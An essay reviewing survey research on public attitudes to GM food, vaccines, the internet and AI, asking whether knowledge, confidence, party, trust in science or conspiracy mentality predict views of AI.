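The traditional explanation for the gap between scientists and the public is that the public knows too little. In December 2017, a team of American and Canadian researchers tested this explanation on 501 American adults, measuring separately what people knew and what they thought they knew.

Participants rated their opposition to and concern about GM foods, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants then rated their own understanding of GM foods on a single scale. They also judged 15 statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", on a seven-point scale from definitely true to definitely false. A "definitely" answer earned 3 points if it was right and lost 3 if it was wrong, so totals could range from −45 to 45.

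Each step up in opposition went with 1.35 fewer points on the quiz and 0.26 more points of self-rated understanding. Compared with people who had no opposition, those with the maximum scored about 8 points lower on the quiz and rated their understanding about 1.6 points higher. Among people with mild views, those who scored better on the quiz rated their understanding higher, but among the most extreme opponents, those who scored worse gave themselves higher ratings.

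These are differences between averages. The individual links are weak, and opponents and supporters of GM food overlap widely in how much they know. The test statistics imply a correlation of about −0.21 between opposition and quiz score, and about 0.29 between opposition and self-rated understanding. A guess based on a person's quiz score about whether their opposition is above or below the median would be right about 57% of the time.

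The result held when the researchers controlled for education, counted answers only as right or wrong, and asked for the self-rating before the questions about opposition. It also held for gene therapy, which fewer people strongly opposed. In European data from 2005, greater opposition was associated with less knowledge in 20 of 25 countries.

A more serious worry is that the quiz and the self-rating cover different things. Someone might know a great deal about herbicides and seed patents but little about electrons. Using only the five statements about genetics gave nearly identical results, but a person can know that all plants have DNA without knowing how farmers use GM crops.

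In an online follow-up, the researchers asked people for their main reason for objecting. Food safety or health was named by 73%, and extreme opponents named it more often than moderates did. This fits poorly with the idea that most opponents are indifferent to risk. People may feel a moral aversion and then cite safety because it sounds more respectable, or they may answer "no matter how minor the risks" without believing that the risks could be minor.

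Nicholas Light and four colleagues extended the test in 2022 to seven issues on which scientists largely agree, including nuclear power, vaccination and climate change. PsyPost's *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (2022) describes a quiz of 34 true-or-false statements and a seven-point scale on which people rated their own knowledge. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus again tended to score lowest and rate themselves highest. In Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Light suggests that teaching people the facts has worked poorly because people who think they already know a lot have little reason to learn.

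### Confidence at both ends

These studies measured opposition on a scale that started at "none", so they couldn't separate enthusiasts from people who didn't care. For *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 2,000 British adults in 2021, asking how strongly they agreed or disagreed that "the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers".

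Self-rated understanding was lowest among people with attitudes near the middle and rose toward both extremes, with a correlation of 0.27 on the favourable side and −0.12 on the unfavourable side. Strong supporters had better grounds for feeling well informed than strong opponents did, because they scored higher on a 12-item quiz. The strongest American opponents had been the least knowledgeable group, but the strongest British opponents were not.

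The U shape may also explain why *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports a conflicting result, that people who thought they knew more were *more* likely to accept that GM food is safe. If confidence rises more steeply on the favourable side, a straight line fitted to everyone can slope upwards, while one fitted only to degrees of opposition slopes downwards. Feeling well informed seems to predict how strongly people hold a view of GM food better than whether that view is favourable.

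### When knowledge widens the divide

*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* summarises a large American survey by Kahan's group. Concern about climate change was related to worldview but had almost no relation to science literacy on its own. People with different cultural or political outlooks were further apart when they had more scientific knowledge.

Drummond and Fischhoff checked whether this was specific to climate change, using General Social Survey data from 2006 and 2010 on six topics. They measured education by a person's highest qualification, whether they had taken science courses at both school and college, and their science literacy score from 0 to 11. The table counts only results that meet the study's strict threshold of *P* < 0.01.

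| Topic | Political divide | Religious divide | Political divide is wider among people with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Education, science courses, science literacy |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Education, science courses, science literacy |
| Big Bang | Yes | Yes | Education, science courses |
| Climate change | Yes | No | Science courses, science literacy |
| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | None of these |
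| GM food | No | No | None of these |

The climate result comes from only 141 respondents, but it agrees with the larger survey by Kahan's group. The GM result dates from 2006, and Pew's figures from ten years later suggest that the parties had still not divided over GM food.

Drummond and Fischhoff offer several explanations for the pattern. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. Education may raise their confidence faster than their knowledge. They may also be more likely to know which position their party or church has taken. That would explain why GM food is different, since neither party had taken a position on it in 2006.

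These findings suggest that people who know more science tend to agree more with scientists, and therefore with each other, as long as no party or religious movement has taken up the issue. Once one has, the best-informed members of opposing groups tend to disagree the most. If the same pattern holds for AI, explaining the technology to the public would reduce disagreement more before the parties take sides than afterwards.

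There are exceptions. Religious people were less favourable to nanotechnology, but the gap did not grow with education, perhaps because religious groups had not publicised their views. But in the nanotechnology experiment that Lord describes, balanced information split participants by worldview even though the parties had no position on the subject, so a political divide isn't strictly necessary for information to polarise people.

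Knowledge can still predict people's views after an issue becomes political. *Understanding factual belief polarization* notes that highly educated people are less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though ideology predicts their views best. In the 2017 survey, another 499 people took the same quiz and answered questions about climate change instead of GM food. Among liberals and moderates, but not conservatives, people with lower scores tended to doubt the consensus more.

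The kind of knowledge may matter too. In *Contested science*, people who could better judge how well they had interpreted evidence were less likely to become more extreme after seeing it. On climate change, 12% of participants moved further in the direction they already favoured, compared with 9% on nanotechnology. That difference is smaller than might be expected between a "polarised" and an "unpolarised" topic.

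Even where the rule holds, it describes who agrees with scientists, and teaching people science may not change their views. Trust in scientists may matter more. Drummond and Fischhoff's coefficients imply that one step up a three-step scale of confidence in scientists was associated with the same increase in willingness to eat GM food as nearly five more correct answers on the 11-point quiz. Greater trust went with acceptance of the science on all six topics, and that link was no stronger or weaker among educated, conservative or religious people.

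### Opposition to GM food or distrust of science

Opposition to GM food should help predict alarm about AI if it is part of a general distrust of science, but not if it is mostly about food and genes. Fonseca and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations, and their data on GM attitudes are among the more recent. In 2021, British opinion clustered around the middle of the scale. Only about 5% strongly disagreed that the advantages of GM food outweigh the dangers, and political identity made no difference. Older people were more opposed, whereas in Pew's American survey younger people were more likely to see a health risk.

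The same participants also rated two statements about modern genetic science that named no particular technology: that claims about its benefits are greatly exaggerated, and that the people in charge of it "cannot be trusted to act in society's interests". Answers to these two statements correlated at 0.44, but each correlated with the GM answer at only about 0.19. Of the 105 people who most strongly rejected GM food, 13 (12%) were strongly negative on at least one of the two statements, compared with about 3% of all respondents. Strong general distrust was therefore more common among strong GM opponents than among respondents overall, but most of these opponents did not express it.

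The wording probably exaggerates the contrast. Agreeing with either general statement counted as a negative attitude, while agreeing with the GM statement counted as a positive one. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore make the two general answers look more closely related to each other, and less related to the GM answer, than they really are. Until someone repeats the test with balanced wording, the British data suggest that people's views of GM food are related to their trust in scientists, but much too weakly to support the old accusation that some people fear every new technology.

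## Vaccines and the growth of a party divide

American surveys from 2006 and 2016 found no party divide over GM food. The parties hardly differed over childhood vaccines in those years either, but they now differ sharply, and polls tracked the change as it happened. Vaccination is therefore a good case for testing whether a trait that predicts people's attitudes toward a technology in one decade still predicts them in the next.

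### Opinion before the pandemic

In 2014, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, studied about 2,300 American adults and found that Democrats and Republicans alike saw the risks of childhood vaccines as low and the benefits as high. Roughly three-quarters of the public had a positive attitude, and neither religiosity nor scientific knowledge made a meaningful difference. The study found no support for two rival explanations of vaccine resistance from the early 2010s, when some commentators blamed conservatives who distrust all government advice and others blamed egalitarians who distrust large companies.

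The Cultural Cognition Project classified people by how they rated other disputed risks, instead of using its usual worldview questions. One scale covered "public safety" risks such as pollution, guns and second-hand smoke, and the other covered "social deviancy" risks such as legal marijuana, legal prostitution and sex education in schools. Someone who worries about guns and pollution but not about marijuana or sex education resembles a typical liberal, and someone with the opposite worries resembles a typical conservative. Among participants who had read nothing about vaccines, the project estimated that 84% of the liberal type and 74% of the conservative type would agree that the benefits of recommended childhood vaccines outweigh the risks.

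People's answers about vaccines were consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.94. Those who thought vaccines might cause autism also tended to link them to cancer, diabetes and even a fictional disease. The Cultural Cognition Project concluded that such answers reflect a general feeling about vaccines and reveal little about specific beliefs. Questions about AI could have the same problem. A person who agrees that AI may cause human extinction might have considered the possibility, or might simply dislike AI.

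Kahan's group also argued that claims of growing resistance to vaccination were false. National vaccination rates had stayed at or above 90% for over a decade, and fewer than 1% of young children had received no vaccines. Opinion changed more than behaviour. Walker (2026), in the Truthout article *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers*, reports Gallup polling in which the share of Americans who call it extremely or very important that parents vaccinate their children fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019. According to Gallup, the decline took place between 2001 and 2015 in almost every part of the population, and attitudes within each party then stayed fairly flat. The decline therefore came well before the pandemic and did not follow party lines.

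### How the HPV vaccine became political

By then, the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, had already divided people. In the 2000s, officials proposed vaccinating all adolescent girls. Kahan recounts in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that in every state but one, political disputes blocked laws requiring the vaccine.

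The link with sex can't be the whole explanation, because hepatitis B also spreads through sex and its vaccine caused no such fight. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, trace the difference to decisions by the HPV vaccine's manufacturer. The hepatitis B vaccine, like every other required childhood vaccine, had gone through an administrative approval process that attracted little political attention. The manufacturer's decisions instead put the HPV vaccine before state legislatures, where the parties took sides. The comparison covers only two cases, which also differed in other ways, such as the HPV campaign's focus on adolescent girls. Still, it supports Kahan's view that local history determines what a technology comes to mean to each camp.

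In experiments on the HPV vaccine, Kahan and his collaborators found that people tended to believe whichever claims suited their cultural outlook, including the claim that vaccinated girls would have more unsafe sex. People divided further when they saw signs that groups were in conflict over the vaccine, whether explicit, as in a news report, or as subtle as the appearance of a fictional advocate.

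### Can talk of a divide create one?

Kahan feared that childhood vaccines would go the same way if commentators kept presenting them as part of a culture war. His group's 2014 study included an experiment to test this. Participants read one of four texts:

- a news story unrelated to vaccines, for the control group
- a news story about a looming health crisis caused by "declining vaccine rates"
- a press release in the style of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, accurately reporting that rates were high and steady
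- an opinion piece that presented climate scepticism, disbelief in evolution and the belief that vaccines cause autism as stages of a mutating "anti-science virus"

Participants then read a statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics on vaccine testing and safety. The Cultural Cognition Project estimated that 73% of the conservative type in the control group had confidence in the academy's judgment that vaccines are safe and effective, compared with 64% of those who had read the opinion piece. Confidence rose among the liberal type, and the gap between the two types widened by 14 percentage points. The two shifts nearly cancelled out in the average, so a poll that reported only national totals would have missed the effect.

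Neither of the other two texts about vaccines lowered the conservative type's confidence in this way. But readers of the crisis story greatly overestimated how many parents refuse vaccines. The Cultural Cognition Project considers this dangerous, because people are less willing to contribute to a common good, such as herd immunity, when they think others aren't contributing.

The 14-point figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 23 points. The effect also comes from reading a single article, and it may fade. The opinion piece was openly partisan and showed contempt for people who reject evolution or doubt climate change, so conservative readers may have been reacting to an insult rather than to the divide it reported. The experiment is good evidence that hostile commentary can polarise opinion on vaccines, but it doesn't show that a neutral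 report of a party gap would do so.

The opinion piece closely resembles the accusation that people who worry about AI are the same people who feared nuclear reactors and GM maize. Both treat separate opinions as symptoms of one hostile attitude. If Kahan is right, repeating the accusation could help create the link it describes.

### COVID-19 and the vaccines that came before it

*Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have "spilled over" to other, unrelated vaccines*, an analysis in a Harvard journal on misinformation, compared surveys of Americans from before and after the pandemic. It reports that liberals became more positive about the vaccines for flu, chickenpox, HPV, and measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), while conservatives became more negative.

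These changes are hard to explain by the properties of the vaccines. Manufacturers had developed the COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast, and some used mRNA technology that was new to mass vaccination. A cautious person could have doubted them for those reasons and still trusted the MMR vaccine, which had been used for decades. The pandemic also gave liberals no new reason to favor the chickenpox vaccine. The changes make more sense if vaccination in general had become a sign of which political side a person was on. However, comparing surveys over time can't separate the influence of politicians from that of lockdowns, vaccine mandates or other events of those years.

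The trend in national opinion on vaccines depends on the question asked. The table compares Gallup's figures on importance with a series on safety from *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2026).

| Year | Vaccinating children is extremely or very important | Childhood vaccines are "very safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 94% | – |
| 2019 | 84% | 54% |
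| 2022 | – | 70% |
| 2024 | 69% | – |
| 2025 | – | 63% |
| 2026 | 72% | 57% |

Belief that vaccines are important remains well below its 2019 level, while belief that they are safe is slightly above it, after rising and falling during and after the pandemic.

*Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), Gallup's own account of its October 2026 poll, describes attitudes as less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. Walker reports that only 27% of Republicans consider vaccination extremely or very important, down from 52% in 2019. Those figures probably count only "extremely important", since the national total could hardly reach 72% if so few Republicans gave either answer. The parties are easier to compare on another question from the poll, where 93% of Democrats but only 61% of Republicans rejected the idea that vaccines are more dangerous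 than the diseases they prevent.

Pew Research Center (2025) found a gap of the same size, with 80% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans extremely or very confident that childhood vaccines are highly effective at preventing serious illness. This 32-point gap is much wider than the 10-point gap between the opposing cultural types in 2014, although the questions and groups differed.

Even so, party is a poor guide to what an individual thinks. In a survey with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, guessing that every Democrat was highly confident and every Republican was not would be right for 80% of the Democrats and 52% of the Republicans, or 66% of people overall. Guessing that everyone was highly confident would be right for 64%. The AUC for party would be about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

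Despite the headline gap, the parties also agree on several questions about childhood vaccines. In a 2025 survey of parents by KFF, a health research organisation, 90% said it was important for children in their community to get the MMR vaccine and 84% were confident that it was safe, including large majorities in both parties. In the spring 2026 Harvard poll, 77% of adults, including majorities across party lines, said parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school.

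Disagreement is greater over who should decide. *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, from the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, reports that 85% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans want medical scientists to play a major role in decisions about childhood vaccines, while 46% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans want parents of young children to play a major role. This is similar to a 2014 finding that people of all outlooks supported vaccination but split by party over proposals to restrict exemptions.

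The federal government has since changed its position on some of these questions. In early 2026 the Trump administration reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. Later that year Trump issued an executive order calling for further changes, including splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate injections, according to KFF (2026). In the Harvard poll, trust in the CDC's health recommendations had fallen from 77% to 50% in a year. People who distrusted the CDC in 2021 probably had doubts about vaccines, but people who distrust it in 2026 may do so because they think it recommends too few.

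This makes vaccine attitudes an unstable predictor of views on AI. In 2014, Americans' answers to vaccine questions were almost unrelated to their party, but today they partly reflect it. Those answers will therefore help predict attitudes to AI wherever the parties divide over AI, even if nobody connects the two technologies.

### Different doubts about different sciences

Work by the psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues, mostly from before the pandemic, suggests that doubts about different sciences have different sources. The recent party divide over vaccines may therefore not mean that conservatives have become hostile to science in general. *Spiritual skepticism?* (Rutjens and van der Lee, 2020) summarises earlier American studies, in which political conservatism predicted scepticism about climate change and religiosity predicted scepticism about vaccines. Scepticism about GM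 food had no ideological source.

Rutjens and van der Lee then surveyed two groups of Dutch volunteers, 268 in 2018 and 218 in 2019. In this more secular country, religiosity consistently predicted only the rejection of evolution. How spiritual people considered themselves was the most consistent predictor of vaccine scepticism. The researchers suggest that spiritual people look for truth in personal experience, which is hard to reconcile with the methods of science.

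In a larger study, *Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries*, Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues tested whether these patterns hold elsewhere. They analysed answers from 5,973 people, with 169 to 357 in each country. Participants rated one statement on each topic from 1 to 7. The vaccine statement was "Vaccinations cause autism", and the GM statement was "Genetic modification of foods is a safe and reliable technology", which the researchers scored in reverse.

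The table converts the study's coefficients into points on the seven-point scale. Each figure is the predicted difference in scepticism between people with the highest and lowest possible scores on one trait, if they score the same on the others. A dash means the link did not reach the study's threshold of *P* < 0.01. The analysis left out China, where the survey had no question on spirituality.

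| Trait | Climate change | Vaccines | GM food | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political conservatism | +1.25 | +0.41 | – | +0.54 |
| Spirituality | – | +0.40 | – | – |
| Religious orthodoxy | – | – | – | +2.14 |
| Science literacy | – | −0.89 | −1.62 | −1.12 |
| Faith in science | −0.83 | −0.57 | −1.36 | −1.55 |

Politics matters most for attitudes to climate change, religious orthodoxy for evolution, and science literacy for GM food. For vaccine scepticism, moving from one end of the scale to the other makes the same small difference for conservatism as for spirituality, and about twice as much difference for science literacy. This doesn't quite fit the usual summary, in which spirituality predicts vaccine scepticism and ideology does not.

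The vaccine figures are small partly because few people believed the statement about autism. The average rating was 1.86 out of 7, and 1.46 in the United States, so there was little scepticism to explain. Using a single question, which measures views imprecisely, would also weaken the links. Their small size may be why the Cultural Cognition Project reported that scientific knowledge made no *meaningful* difference to American views of vaccines, while Rutjens and colleagues found a statistically clear link across countries. The samples were mostly volunteers, two-thirds of them men. They answered before COVID-19 vaccines existed, so the small link with conservatism probably understates the one in the United States today.

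Faith in science, which the study measured with items such as "Science is the most efficient means of attaining truth", is the only trait in the table clearly linked to all four topics. General distrust of science therefore contributes to each kind of scepticism, but so do more specific causes. Someone's doubts about vaccines are weak evidence of what they think about GM food, and there is no reason to expect them to be better evidence of what they think about AI. A later Dutch study examined AI alongside nanotechnology and gene editing.

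### Conspiracy belief as a bridge to AI

Vaccine and AI attitudes might still go together if some people suspect that powerful groups are hiding the truth about both. Rutjens and van der Lee list conspiracy thinking among the traits that earlier researchers had linked to science scepticism. For AI, the evidence comes from *Attitudes Towards AI*, in which Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) ran three studies. They used the first two to develop a 12-item questionnaire on how people think, feel and intend to behave toward AI in general. In the third, they used the questionnaire to find out which personality traits go with a positive or negative attitude.

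That study had 298 participants, all Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They also completed a five-item measure of *conspiracy mentality*, the tendency to see secret plots behind events. One item, for example, was about whether important things happen that the public never hears about. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality had more negative attitudes to AI, with a standardised coefficient of −0.22. Adding this trait to a model that included age, gender and eight other personality traits raised the explained variance by 4 percentage points, to 14%.

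The sample of 298 makes the direction of this link fairly convincing, especially since the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but it is too small to establish how strong the link is. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10, which is negligible in practice, to about −0.34. Two-thirds of the participants were men, and because participants were paid to do online tasks, they may be unusually comfortable with technology. Stein and colleagues call for replication with other samples.

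It is also unclear how specific the link is. Kahan and Hilgard, in *The impact of pathogen-disgust sensitivity on vaccine and GM food risk perceptions*, examined the popular idea that disgust explains worry about vaccines and GM food. People who were more easily disgusted did worry more about both, but they also worried more about things with no plausible connection to disgust, such as flying in commercial airliners. Conspiracy mentality could likewise go with a negative view of many things, in which case we would learn little from it about vaccines and AI in particular.

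Even taken at face value, the link between vaccine scepticism and dislike of AI through conspiracy mentality is weak. When two attitudes are related only through a shared trait, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with that trait. If conspiracy mentality correlates at 0.5 with vaccine scepticism, which is a generous assumption, and at 0.22 with dislike of AI, the two attitudes would correlate at 0.11, and only 54% of people would fall on the same side of the median for both.

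The study measured how people evaluate AI, so it offers no direct evidence about their views on catastrophe or the pace of AI development. Conspiracy mentality might even work in the opposite direction for those views. A person who suspects that powerful companies hide the truth could dislike AI and still dismiss extinction warnings from their executives as a ploy to win favourable laws.

Stein and colleagues also didn't ask about vaccines. They mention the rumour that COVID-19 vaccines secretly inject people with AI nanotechnology, but the rumour doesn't show how often people distrust both vaccines and AI. Researchers could test the link directly by asking the same people several questions about each technology and recording their party and conspiracy mentality. Recording party would be essential in the United States, because party could now produce a correlation between vaccine and AI attitudes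 even among people who have never suspected a conspiracy.

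## The internet, early adoption and familiarity

People had to choose to go online, and they could then judge the internet from their own experience. Nuclear power and GM food are different, because people use nuclear electricity without dealing with a reactor and few shoppers know which foods contain GM ingredients. The internet is therefore the natural precedent for the hopeful forecast that people will fear AI only until they use it. If this forecast is right, personal use should predict views of AI, and worry should fall as use spreads.

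### Early enthusiasm and early worries

The forecast's picture of the 1990s is doubtful. In 1995, 42% of American adults had never heard of the internet, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. But in the Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1995), 64% of adults liked computers and technology, 24% had mixed feelings and only 4% disliked them. The question didn't ask about anxiety, and some people with mixed feelings were probably nervous. But the common worries were about particular harms, such as lost privacy and online pornography.

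Pew Research Center's *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* describes a survey from late 1998, when internet use had more than doubled. Each table cell gives the 1995 figure followed by the 1998 figure.

| View | All adults | Online users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like computers and technology | 64% → 61% | 89% → 79% | 59% → 51% |
| Worry at least somewhat that computers invade their privacy | 50% → 54% | 44% → 50% | 51% → – |
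| Want a law against pornography on computer networks | 52% → 57% | 42% → 51% | 53% → 61% |

Millions of people gained experience with the internet in those three years, but Americans as a whole did not come to like computers more. Liking fell by 8 to 10 points among both users and non-users, yet the national figure hardly moved.

Selection can explain this. If the people who like a technology most try it first, the next users will like it less than the first users but more than the people who still don't use it. When they go online, they lower the average among users by joining and among non-users by leaving, even if nobody changes their mind. The 1998 figures imply that a little over a third of adults were online by then. If nobody's opinion of computers had changed, just over 70% of the newcomers would have liked computers before they went online.

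In 1995, the Times Mirror Center checked for selection effects by comparing online users with non-users of similar income, education, age, sex, race and region. Among these non-users, 71% liked computers, so demographics accounted for 12 points of the 30-point gap between users and non-users. The other 18 points could come from going online or from an earlier liking for technology.

Many people approved of the internet and still worried about it. *Whom to Protect And How* (Altman, Benson and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1999 poll in which 68% of Americans said the internet was making life better and 14% said it was making life worse. In the same poll, 85% called dangerous strangers contacting children a major problem, and 56% said the same about loss of privacy. People were fairly relaxed about work, with 43% expecting computers to create more jobs and 32% expecting fewer.

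Some worries were stronger among people with more internet experience. In the 1998 survey, 29% of parents who went online worried more about what their children might see on the internet than on television, compared with 23% of all parents. The University of Pennsylvania's *National Survey Shows Parents Deeply Fearful About the Internet's Influence* reported that 78% of surveyed parents in homes with computers were concerned that their children might give away personal information. Pew Research Center's *Americans want a privacy guarantee* reported that 84% of internet users in 2000 were concerned about businesses or strangers getting data about them.

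In the 1999 poll, about half of internet users still wanted the government to regulate internet content more than television and newspapers, compared with 65% of non-users. Only about a third of Americans saw a need for more regulation of the internet in general, but 60% favoured restrictions on threatening content such as bomb-making instructions, even if this limited free speech somewhat. Asking only about regulation in general would therefore have understated support for specific restrictions.

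### Predicting use and predicting judgment

Research on who takes up a technology mostly follows the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose theory of the *diffusion of innovations* describes how new products and practices spread. *Interdependent technology attributes and the diffusion of consumer electronics* (van Rijnsoever, van Hameren and colleagues, 2009) summarises the theory as saying that an innovation spreads faster if it is better than what it replaces, fits how people live, is simple, and is easy to try and to see in use. Early studies credited these attributes with explaining 49–87% of the rate of adoption. But those studies all examined farming innovations, and a rate of adoption describes a whole population, so it doesn't identify which individuals will adopt.

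The technologies people already own help predict whether they will adopt a new one. A *technology cluster* is a set of technologies that people see as related, so that adopting one encourages them to adopt the others. LaRose and Hoag (1996), in *Organizational adoptions of the internet and the clustering of innovations*, studied 233 businesses in a midwestern state. They found that a business's adoption of related computer and telecommunications technologies was a better predictor of internet adoption than its general innovativeness. Vishwanath and Chen (2006), in *Technology clusters*, likewise report that owning related products predicts adoption better than an innovation's attributes do, but they criticise earlier researchers for deciding which products were related without a systematic method.

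These findings support specific links between technologies more than a general taste for novelty. A firm that already has a computer network gains more from an internet connection than a firm without one, regardless of its managers' attitudes to progress. By the same logic, someone who had a modem in 1995 probably uses a chatbot today, but their views on reactors and GM maize should be much less useful for predicting chatbot use. Chatbots have more in common with email than with vaccines, so email use and trust in social media are worth testing as predictors, as researchers have done with the World Values Survey.

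However, the factors that predict who will use a technology may not predict what those people think it does to society. By 1956, 83% of American homes had a television, but in 1999 only 46% of Americans thought television was making life better, while 34% thought it was making life worse. Pew Research Center (2007) classified people separately by the devices they owned, what they did with them and how they felt about them. Some people owned a lot of technology but could have been content without it, while others owned little but liked it a lot.

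Younger Americans use AI more than older Americans but view its effects on society more negatively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults in which 57% of those under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

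### Opinion on AI in 20 economies

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, applied diffusion theory to judgments about AI instead of its use. In their version, uncertainty holds people back from a new technology, and awareness, knowledge and trust reduce that uncertainty. They analysed Pew Research Center telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020, well before ChatGPT. The interviewers asked whether the development of AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society, which is a measure of AI evaluation. The analysis excluded the 14% who answered "both", "neither" or "don't know", or refused to answer.

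The middle column of the table shows the share of variance each predictor explained after controlling for the others. An odds ratio above 1 means that higher scores on that predictor went with a more favourable view of AI.

| Predictor | Variance explained | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 5.0% | varies |
| Believing science has a positive effect on society | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| Trust in institutions | 1.3% | 1.66 |
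| Being male | 0.8% | 1.53 |
| Education | 0.4% | 1.15 |
| Religiousness | 0.4% | 0.84 |
| Believing public investment in science is worthwhile | 0.3% | 1.39 |
| Rating news coverage of science highly | 0.1% | 1.12 |
| Following science news | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| Age | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The odds ratios make the link look stronger than the shares of variance do. Suppose someone who thinks science does equal good and harm has a 65% chance of calling AI good, or odds of 1.86 to 1. With an odds ratio of 1.72, a similar person who thinks science does mostly good would have odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance. The difference is noticeable, but both groups include many people who call AI good and many who call it bad.

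All the predictors together explained 14% of the variance. The model classified 70% of people correctly, compared with about 66% for guessing that everybody thought AI was good. Its advantage over that guess was largest in some of the more divided countries. In the United States, the model was right for 67% of people and the guess for 57%, while in India both were right for 83%.

Rice and Wu take these results as support for diffusion theory. The results support the theory's part about trust better than its part about awareness, since following science news made almost no difference. But the test of awareness was indirect, because the survey had no questions about whether people had used AI or knew anything about it. The survey also left out political ideology.

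Where people lived mattered more to their views of AI than any other single characteristic. The share calling AI good ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India. It was at least 78% in Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but only 56% in the United States and 54% in the United Kingdom. Trust and a positive view of science were linked to approval almost everywhere, so they don't explain why the averages differ so much. A prediction that works within one country could therefore fail badly when used to compare an Indian with a French person.

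### Chatbot users and everyone else

The 2024 American survey in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* asked, "How frequently have you used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT?" Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen compared the answers of 1,330 adults with their support for developing AI and their concern about eight possible outcomes, each on a seven-point scale. The outcomes included job losses, faked election material, telephone scams and robots that become conscious. None was human extinction or loss of control, so a low concern score doesn't mean someone dismisses those risks.

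Among people with the same demographics, party and views on science and innovation, those who had used an AI tool scored 0.86 points higher on support for AI development than those who hadn't, but only 0.26 points lower on concern about AI.

Concern followed people's principles more closely. Predicted concern differed by about 1.3 points between people who most strongly agreed and those who most strongly disagreed that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications, while predicted support for development differed by only about 0.4 points. Predicted concern was about 1 point lower, and support 1.3 points higher, among people who thought science can overcome almost any problem than among those who thought it replaces old problems with new ones. Palm and colleagues call this trust in science, but the question is closer to science optimism. Party made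 no clear difference to either outcome.

The link with precaution is partly circular. The statement about precaution mentions AI by name, so people may agree with it because AI worries them. The question about science doesn't have this problem, so its smaller link is more informative about how well older views predict AI attitudes.

Other surveys also find that users are more favourable towards AI. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) used American data from August 2024 and found that the odds of expecting a more positive impact from AI were about 1.7 times as high for users of generative AI as for non-users with similar demographics and ideology. According to the study, using AI may make people optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to use it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reverses the usual model by treating worry about AI's effects on society as a predictor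 of AI use.

There is good reason to suspect selection here too. The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots cite lack of interest, rather than lack of access or skill, as the reason. These people differed from users before either group had any experience with chatbots. To measure how use affects opinion, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start using chatbots, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

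### Rising use without falling worry

Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as more of them have used it, which suggests that familiarity does not calm people much. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although a change of wording in 2026 makes the comparison inexact. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share who felt more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" stayed at 50–52% over the same period. The big increase, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was introducing many people to the technology.

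The national figure has held steady, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026 the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Familiarity might explain the fall in the older group, but it can't easily explain the rise among young adults, since they use AI more.

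Other polls show AI use and worry about AI both rising over the past year. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Part of that increase came from people who previously had no opinion, but among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good still rose from 54% to 62%.

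Whether the familiarity claim holds up depends on the years compared. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share saying AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, which appeared to support the claim, then returned to 39% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, more people came to feel knowledgeable about AI, but fewer felt positive about it.

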